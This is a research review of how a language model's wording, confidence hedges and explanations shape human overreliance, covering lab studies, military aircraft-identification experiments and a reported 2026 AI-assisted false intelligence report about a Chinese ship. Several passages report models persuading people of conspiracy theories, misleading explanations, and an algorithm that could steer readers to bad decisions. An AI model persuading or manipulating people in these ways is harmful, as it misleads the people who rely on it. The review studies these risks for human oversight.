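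For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with an internal confidence of 0.46 would open with "I am not sure". The researchers simulated this rule rather than having participants use a system that followed it. They kept only the ratings where a participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
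| Calibration error, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Matching closed about a third to two-thirds of the discrimination gap and reduced calibration error for all three models. On the trivia questions, readers became better calibrated than the model, which had been somewhat underconfident.

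These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they then reported. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, both still better than with default explanations. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The example printed in the paper keeps the reasons almost word for word, yet matching the wording to the model's confidence gave readers an AUC of 0.68 to 0.69. The improvement therefore seems to come from the statement of certainty rather than better reasons.

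Readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and their accuracy was about the same as the model's (51% versus 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% versus 47% with PaLM 2). When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

This is to be expected of readers who don't know the subject. Suppose a model is unsure, and its answer has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, so to a reader who can't tell them apart, each has a 20% chance, and the model's answer is still the best choice. Knowing that the answer is doubtful would help a reader who could look it up, ask a colleague or put off the decision, but the experiment didn't test any of these.

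### Explanations for wrong answers

Average confidence can hide what happens when a model is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined this by asking 80 Prolific participants to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool one another. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote a short explanation for each claim after receiving ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and its verdict was right 78% of the time. The participants were split into five groups of 16, and each group saw different material.

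| What the reader saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

With only two possible verdicts, 35% accuracy means readers accepted the wrong one 65% of the time. Readers who saw only the claim reached the same wrong verdict 51% of the time, so the explanation misled people in about 14 cases in 100. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was faulty.

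Overall, readers of explanations were about as accurate as readers of passages (74% and 73%) and much faster, at 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. They were 8 points more accurate than readers of passages when ChatGPT was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong, so for these readers explanations would be the better choice as long as the model was wrong less than 8/(8+19), or about 30%, of the time. Current models would probably stay under that limit on claims like these. But if accepting a wrong verdict did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the limit would fall to about 4%. Both limits are rough, because the groups were small, and they assume that a better model's mistakes would be as easy to spot as ChatGPT's.

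Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment with 308 people in August 2024. Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity AI. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

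| What came with the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 26.6% | 68.2% |
| Both | 20.1% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The rates in the last column are high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so most participants would have leaned towards the wrong answer anyway.

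Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers on a seven-point scale. When answers came with an explanation but no sources, right ones averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask. Adding an explanation reduced this to 28%.

Earlier research on other kinds of AI had reached a similar conclusion. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The similar accuracy mattered because, if an AI is much better than people at a task, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results, even if they have learned nothing about when to doubt it. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone,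 but explanations did not add to that gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Newer models can also argue persuasively for either side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The experiments used several leading models, with prompts that allowed lying. Arguments in both directions changed average belief substantially, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative.

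The truth had some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections undid the effect of arguing for one. A model instructed to persuade is also a harsher test than one that errs unintentionally, and a conversation offers many more chances to persuade than a paragraph does.

### What helped readers catch mistakes

Readers sometimes caught a mistake because the explanation contradicted the answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, this was the most common way that people who saw only an explanation reached the correct verdict when ChatGPT was wrong, at 41% of such cases. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then said he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noted that the explanation seemed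 to agree with the claim.

Kim and colleagues found similar contradictions in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers. Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People still accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain part of the difference.

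Sources reduced overreliance by 10 points when there was no explanation, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who opened at least one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the ones a model provides. Participants clicked slightly less often when there was also an explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. Some said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

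Si and colleagues also tried showing readers ChatGPT's case for and against each claim, without a verdict. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation would have been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it would have been right. Readers had to decide which case was stronger, and ChatGPT could write a convincing one for the wrong side. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The explanation against it correctly put him fifth, while the one in favour repeated that he was third. The two-sided version did about as well as the Wikipedia passages when ChatGPT was wrong and somewhat worse when it was right.

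Adding explanations to a system that otherwise gives none may have no effect. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a conventional statistical model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The model was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a sentence or two about how each fact in the person's profile might have contributed to the prediction. GPT-4 had no information about how the model worked, so its explanations were only plausible justifications.

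The first experiment had 284 participants. Some saw no analyses, some saw them all at once and some saw them one by one in random order. Accuracy, overreliance and underreliance did not differ significantly among the groups. This may be because the analyses often supported different answers, whereas the explanations in the other experiments mostly argued for one. For example, GPT-4 might write that a person's occupation made a high income more likely and that their age made it less likely. Each group also had only 40 to 61 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

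Li and colleagues then wrote an algorithm to choose which analyses to show. It predicted what a person would decide unaided, combined that with the statistical model's prediction to get a better guess at the truth, and picked the analyses most likely to move the reader towards that guess. In a second experiment, with 844 participants, choosing analyses this way led to significantly less overreliance in both tasks than showing none or presenting them in any of the other ways tested.

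However, the readers hadn't necessarily become better at judging reasons. When the algorithm predicted that the recommendation was probably wrong, only 11% of the analyses it showed for the income task supported the recommendation, compared with 64% when it predicted that the recommendation was probably right. It selected reasons that led readers to the same conclusion as its prediction. The researchers point out that someone with other aims could use the same method to lead people to bad decisions.

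### When checking costs less than solving

Evidence so far suggests that explanations seldom reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, argues that this is because researchers have mostly tested explanations that are about as hard to check as the task is to do. The paper proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer, or of working it out themselves, against the risk of accepting it.

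The paper puts this in words, but a simple formula captures the idea. Let $w$ be the chance, as the reader sees it, that the answer is wrong, and $L$ the cost of accepting a wrong answer. Let $S$ be the effort of solving the task alone and $C$ the effort of checking the answer with the help of the explanation. If checking or solving would reveal any mistake, a reader who wants to keep the total cost down accepts the answer unchecked when

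$$w\,L<\min(S,\,C)$$

Suppose that solving a task takes 20 minutes, that correcting a mistake would take 50 minutes, and that the reader thinks one answer in five is wrong. Accepting the answer loses 10 minutes on average, so the reader won't spend 20 minutes solving the task. The reader will still accept the answer unchecked if its explanation takes 15 minutes to check, but will check an explanation that takes three minutes, because checking is then the fastest option.

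An explanation can also change $w$. If it persuades the reader that only one answer in 25 is wrong, they would expect to lose only two minutes on average by accepting an answer unchecked, so even a three-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. Most explanations probably reduce overreliance somewhat by making answers easier to check and also increase it somewhat by making them seem safer. The same arithmetic applies if the model really does improve. A reader who then stops checking may be acting sensibly, but will accept every remaining mistake.

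The researchers tested their theory by having 731 people on Prolific solve mazes across five studies. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following it.

The first study varied the size of the mazes. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people overrelied about as much with the highlighted path as without it. In mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the exit without help took a lot of effort, the highlighted path reduced overreliance. The researchers had also expected a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes, so the saving in effort apparently has to be large before people's behaviour changes.

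In later studies, explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money. One of the harder explanations gave the path as a written list of moves, such as "left, up, right, up", which the reader had to trace onto the maze. It contained the same information as the highlighted line but took more work to use. Much of what a language model writes is closer to the list of moves than to the highlighted line.

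This comparison of effort fits most of the other results. Bansal and colleagues' tasks included questions about a written passage, where reading the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so an explanation could do little except persuade. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, most readers didn't know enough physics or law to check an explanation with reasonable effort. More text could then raise their confidence but not their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A reader without access to the classified report that an explanation cites would be in the same position.

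The fact-checking readers could have caught most of ChatGPT's mistakes by reading the Wikipedia passages, but that took two and a half times as long as reading the explanation. For the income and reoffending predictions, checking could not have settled the answer, because a person's age and job don't determine their income and a criminal record doesn't determine whether someone will reoffend.

The comparison doesn't explain everything, because checking the answer about Brazil required only one rough division, yet most people who saw a contradictory explanation still accepted the answer. They may not have noticed that the explanation gave them a way to check it, or may have seen little reason to check in a paid survey that didn't reward accuracy. People in the maze study had already seen the AI make mistakes, because they had practised with it and learned after each practice maze whether they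 had been right.

The researchers also made sure that every wrong suggestion in the mazes had a visible flaw, a line through a wall. Prose usually lacks such a clear sign of error. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain a flaw that the reader can see, as the one about Brazil did, but nine of the 12 that Kim and colleagues used were internally consistent, so readers had to look outside the text to check them.

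## Whether the effects carry over to military operators

Most of the experiments on hedges, explanations and length tested civilians who did not know the subject and had little at stake. The argument that their results apply to military operators has four premises:

1. Lay readers rely more on an answer when its wording is fluent, confident or full of reasons.
2. Operators often cannot check a report independently, which puts them in much the same position as lay readers.
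3. Time pressure and workload make checking rarer still.
4. Training, expertise and accountability do not cancel the effect.

Even if all four are correct, the effect could be smaller in operators than in civilians, because something that does not cancel an effect may still reduce it. The best evidence from military participants comes from an experiment on identifying aircraft, which did not vary the wording of the advice.

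### Readers' response to wording in ordinary use

When a medical search engine used first-person hedges in half its answers, people's agreement with it fell by about 6 percentage points. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging the answers. But the researchers chose the questions in those experiments, and people who ask a model their own questions may pay less attention to its tone.

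Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity, each made up of a model's answer and the user's next message. Users had either shared the conversations publicly or agreed to their use in research. The researchers used a language model to label each reply as accepting the answer, checking it (as in "What is your source?") or challenging it, for example with a correction. Of the 368,644 replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it.

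They then searched the answers for certain kinds of wording and compared the replies, allowing for the topic, the model, the length of the answer and the stage of the conversation. For hedges and checking, their measure is

$$\text{relative risk ratio}=\frac{\Pr(\text{check}\mid\text{hedge})\,/\,\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{hedge})}{\Pr(\text{check}\mid\text{no hedge})\,/\,\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{no hedge})}$$

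A ratio of 1 means that users check hedged answers no more often than unhedged ones. If users check 15 unhedged answers for every 100 they accept, a ratio of 1.10 means they check 16 or 17 hedged answers for every 100 they accept.

| Wording in the answer | Ratio for checking (95% interval) | Ratio for challenging (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 1.10 (1.07 to 1.14) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |
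| Confident wording | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.11) | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11) |
| Appeals to research, reports or experts | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.35) | 1.07 (1.04 to 1.10) |

Users were slightly more likely to question a hedged answer, consistent with the experiments. They were also slightly more likely to challenge a confident one, which the confidence heuristic would not predict. All these ratios are small. The 6-point fall in agreement in the medical experiment corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4, although disagreeing with an answer isn't quite the same as questioning it in writing.

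These are correlations, so they do not refute the laboratory results. Models may hedge more on hard questions, whose answers users might have questioned anyway, and a user who notices a mistake may object more readily if the model sounded sure. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, and they counted an answer as accepted even if the user looked something up elsewhere before carrying on.

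Still, wording seems to have only a minor influence on how often people openly question a model. Features of the answer predicted the type of reply with an AUC of 0.55, where guessing would give 0.5. The topic, the user's purpose and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, at 0.59. Scepticism also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations about technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in that tenth as conversations about writing. An operator's task and habits may matter more than the phrasing of any one report.

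Algorithm aversion is another reason to doubt that persuasive wording would sway operators. It is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. An officer who distrusts the software might ignore its reports, however well written they are.

But a distrustful reader can still respond to wording. Suppose an officer would accept 30% of wrong assessments in plain wording and 40% in confident wording. That officer overrelies less than most people in the experiments did, but the confident wording still adds one mistake for every ten wrong assessments. Distrust can also be dangerous. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft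 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### What operators can check for themselves

An operator who can see the photograph a model is describing does not have to judge the model's report by its wording. But models often mention evidence without providing it. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the word search used to find these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small audit, and the saved conversations may lack links that users saw. Even allowing for errors in the word search, Biswas and Lin estimate that appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by at least ten to one. Operators have the same problem when a model cites classified reports that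 they cannot open.

A German trial shows how long checking can take even when every source is available. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of deepCOM, a tool based mainly on a language model, with 29 soldiers who were students on a master's course in intelligence and security, not experienced analysts. Each had 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions about the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles, and to rate how likely various claims were. Fourteen soldiers could ask the tool questions, read its summaries and use its automatic labels for people, places and dates. The other 15 had only a keyword search.

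Soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for those without it. Their probability ratings were also closer to those of seven experienced analysts, whose answers the researchers used as the standard. The tool helped most with short factual questions and made no significant difference on questions that needed a longer argument. Its users were no more confident in their judgements than the other soldiers, so there is no sign that its output made them overconfident.

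The tool made some plausible mistakes. It was asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and what signs there were of a conventional explosion without poison gas. The right answers were "none" and "nothing", but the tool got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to answer the question. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers accepted those answers, so the trial does not measure overreliance. They also did not compare writing styles.

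Three soldiers had planned to use the automatic labels but gave up on them because of mistakes such as labelling people as places. Anyone can see a mistake like that at a glance, but a soldier would have had to read the articles to find out that no other nation joined the air strike. The experienced analysts, who had no tool and no time limit, spent an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes on the whole exercise.

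Expert knowledge gives operators some protection against overreliance, because it helps them check claims about things they already know. A specialist in armoured vehicles might notice that a report gives an impossible wheelbase. But to find out whether the vehicle was at a particular crossroads that morning, the specialist depends on the same reports as everyone else.

Military staffs may also have several people review a plan before a commander approves it, a safeguard that participants in most experiments lack. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers judge the plan independently. Suppose each of three officers would miss a certain error 40% of the time. If they judge independently, the error gets past all three only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the second and third officers sign because the first one did, it gets past all three 40% of the time. Officers who all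 read the same persuasive summary would probably fall in between, since whatever misled one could mislead the others.

In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford University's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) gives the example of a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where review failed. The strike reportedly killed 168 people, and American investigators believe US forces carried it out. According to Washington Post reporting he cites, the school was on a US target list, and a preliminary Pentagon review suggested an intelligence error about the location. Gupta argues that the people who approved the strike failed to notice that the intelligence was out of date. It is unclear whether the military's AI targeting system had nominated the school, and nothing in his account suggests that the wording of a report played any part. The case shows that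 an error can get through several layers of approval, which could happen with or without a language model.

### Time pressure and high stakes

People probably check less when they have less time, because checking takes time. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what happens when people can ask an AI for answers. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, like the bat-and-ball problem. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought.

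People performed much better when the AI was accurate than when it was faulty. The difference was 0.81 on Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions. A gap between 70% and 31% correct would give about the same value. Using the AI also made people more confident, even when it had led them into errors. The pattern persisted in a second experiment, which added time pressure. An accurate AI offset some of the harm from time pressure, while a faulty one lowered accuracy with or without time pressure.

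This does not quite establish that people check less when short of time. Gupta makes a stronger claim about the same research, that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of people following a faulty AI instead of overriding it. (Tripling the odds would, for instance, raise a 50% chance of following it to 75%.) In their abstract, Shaw and Nave write only that time pressure changed baseline performance and did not eliminate the pattern. The conditions they describe there differ in the AI's accuracy, the time pressure, and payment with feedback. They do not mention any change in wording, so the results are evidence that people follow an AI when it is wrong, but they do not show how much its wording contributes.

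Relying on a tool when time is short can also be sensible. Even counting the mistakes, the German soldiers did better in their 30 minutes with deepCOM than without it. Time pressure is a problem mainly when it keeps people from catching errors they would otherwise have found.

High stakes might make operators check more, even under pressure. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, and people in the maze experiments overrelied less when they could earn more. But in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a faulty AI made people less accurate even when they received feedback and a reward for each correct answer. A small reward for solving a puzzle is a poor stand-in for a decision about lives, so this is only weak evidence about operators.

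High stakes also lead to checking only if there is time for it. Otherwise the operator has to choose between acting on the report and holding back. Let $w$ be the chance, as the operator sees it, that the report is wrong, $L$ the harm from acting on a wrong report, and $H$ the harm from holding back when the report is right. An operator who wants to keep the expected harm low acts when

$$w\,L<(1-w)\,H$$

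If striking the wrong target would do 50 times as much harm as missing a real one, the operator should act only when $w$ is below 1/51, or about 2%. An operator who thinks there is a 10% chance of error will hold back. But if the report's confident wording persuades the same operator that the chance is only 1%, they will strike. High stakes make people demand more certainty, but wording can still influence how certain they feel.

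### Training and skill in identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how people use advice in a military task. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The control rounds included no advice.

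The advice was a short message in which an AI algorithm or a human analyst identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. It described the source either as one that "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or as still undergoing testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and kept the rest of the wording the same, so the experiment did not test the effect of prose style. They call the description of testing a "confidence" treatment, but it does not express how sure the source was about a particular aircraft.

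People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the source as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. The rate was also about three points higher in the harder rounds, but those rounds showed less of the aircraft and always came last, so the difference cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the AI, at a predicted rate of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. The estimate for the top of the range is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. People who were better at the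 task changed their answer less often after AI advice, 18% of the time if they had got every practice round right and over 25% if they had got none right.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets training to be Army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

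| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to its summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed it when the source was extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed it when the source was still undergoing testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
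| Changed it when the source was an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed it when the source was a human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with such advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public, whether the switching rates come from the paper's text or its tables. The paper does not explain why the two sets of rates differ. The last row comes closest to overreliance as defined at the start, because it leaves out rounds in which the AI was right. Its estimates adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The 95% intervals are 15.0 to 21.3% for the public and 4.4 to 12.1% for the cadets.

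Defense One's report on the study, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), stated that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust a mistaken chatbot. The ratio is correct, since the cadets' rate was 43% of the public's before adjustment and 46% after it. But the advice came in a fixed message about an aircraft, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot. The article also stated that cadets were more likely to look at the tool's own confidence indicators, but they had read a description of how much testing the source of the advice had undergone. Despite the headline, the researchers did not train anyone or compare the cadets before and after training.

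The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, but the description made no significant difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets were well calibrated, and real test results would deserve extra weight. In this experiment, however, the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice separately, so advice from the "extensively tested" source was no more likely to be right. The cadets could not have known that, and they gave some advice more weight because of one reassuring sentence. A language model could write a similar sentence about its own report whether or not it was true.

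According to the paper, the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but judging by their totals, they seem to have included nearly every easier round with AI advice. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice, which makes roughly 519, close to the 516 reported in the paper. If the count did include rounds where the advice matched the first answer, many of the people who "rejected" correct advice may have been right already and had no reason to change their answer.

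Military education is only one possible reason why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. They were also much better at the task, while the public scored little higher in the practice rounds than the 50% expected from guessing. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets all attended an American academy and were mostly men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public.

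Neither greater knowledge of AI nor lower trust in it seems to explain the difference. A person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the other factors were included. The cadets scored slightly higher on the trust questionnaire (0.61 compared with 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), although they were less inclined to think that AI is more accurate than humans.

The overreliance figures also come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. These figures show that cadets are fairly good at rejecting wrong advice they can check. But the argument about operators mainly concerns reports that operators cannot check, where a cadet's greater skill at recognizing wing shapes would not help.

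The results may not apply to the rest of the armed forces either. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The paper recommends similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers. Longer experience with a reliable system might even increase overreliance. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

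An organisation's procedures can also encourage overreliance. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system killed a total of three people. Failures in its automated tracking and identification contributed, as did the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Neither aircraft experiment tested accountability. The cadets got bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total for completing the survey, whether or not their answers were right, and they did not have to justify any decision to a superior. An officer who has to answer for a strike might check a report more carefully. But the officer might also prefer a recommendation that is easy to defend afterwards, and a well-written report with plausible reasons would be easier to defend.

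## Target assessments and mission plans delivered as prose

An analyst who identifies a target usually starts with separate pieces of evidence, such as a satellite image, a radio intercept and a drone video. These differ in age and reliability. If the commander receives them as a single paragraph, the commander can misjudge how likely the conclusion is, even if every sentence is accurate.

### Four likely statements and an uncertain conclusion

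In this invented example, an army is looking for a rocket launcher that belongs to an enemy unit, the 5th Battery. An analyst concludes that the launcher is in a certain warehouse, and that conclusion depends on four inferences.

| Inference | Evidence | Time of the evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a rocket launcher | Satellite image | 3 May, 06:10 | 0.90 |
| It belongs to the 5th Battery | Radio intercept from the same area | 2 May, 21:40 | 0.85 |
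| It drove into the warehouse | Tyre tracks in a drone video | 3 May, 15:30 | 0.80 |
| It is still there | No sighting of it leaving | 4 May, 05:00 | 0.90 |

A language model might turn the table into this:

> Satellite imagery shows a vehicle that is likely a rocket launcher, and radio traffic from the area indicates that it probably belongs to the 5th Battery. Tracks suggest that the launcher moved into the warehouse. There is no sign that it left, so it is likely still inside. The warehouse is therefore the likely location of the 5th Battery's launcher.

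Nothing in the paragraph is false, but the times have gone, and "likely", "probably" and "suggest" have replaced the four probabilities. The last sentence also describes the conclusion as "likely", just as the first describes the identification of the vehicle. If the four inferences are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.90\times0.85\times0.80\times0.90\approx0.55$$

A reader who assumes the conclusion is about as likely to be true as the average inference (86%) will expect about 14 in 100 such assessments to be wrong, but the actual number is 45.

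The inferences might not be independent, since a decoy could produce both a misleading image and misleading tracks. The chance that all four are right still can't be higher than 80%, which is the chance that the weakest one is right. It also can't be lower than 45%, because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances (10, 15, 20 and 10%), or 55%. The average of 86% is therefore too high however the inferences are related. The calculation assumes that the conclusion depends on all four inferences. A commander who wanted to find any rocket launcher, whoever owned it, could ignore the one about the 5th Battery, and the figure would rise to about 65%.

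The misreading could change a decision. At a 14% chance of error, the previous section's rule for acting on an uncertain report allows a strike if hitting the wrong target would do up to about six times as much harm as missing the real one. At a 45% chance of error, the limit is about 1.2 times. The misreading would not matter if a wrong strike would do 50 times as much harm, because neither figure would justify the strike.

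The table also shows what to check next. The weakest inference is that the vehicle drove into the warehouse. Confirming it would raise the overall figure from 55% to 69%, while confirming that the vehicle is a rocket launcher would raise it only to 61%. A reader of the paragraph can't tell which "likely" statement is weakest, or that the last observation was at 5 a.m.

Prose can keep this information. A careful writer could end with "Overall, the chance that the launcher is there is only slightly better than even." Human analysts also wrote vague paragraphs long before language models existed. The numbers in a table are somebody's judgement and can look more exact than they are, and a model can invent a probability as easily as a sentence. The table above also doesn't show that the launcher can only still be in the warehouse if it went in.

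Language models make it very easy to turn notes into a smooth paragraph, though, and they may drop even the word "likely", because they rarely express any degree of certainty unless prompted to. The arithmetic shows how large a reader's mistake could be, but finding out how often operators make it would take an experiment.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in a CNN exclusive, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the intelligence report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. Their sources were anonymous, and other outlets have mostly retold their story.

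According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and distributed it.

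The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that American forces had prepared to intercept the ship, according to four people familiar with the episode who spoke to CNN. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of the four said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

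The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed any of this. It did not respond to CNN before publication, but later that day a Pentagon official gave a Spanish news agency a statement that neither confirmed nor denied the story (Europa Press, *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). The official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational plans", citing operational security and department policy, and said the department was committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence.

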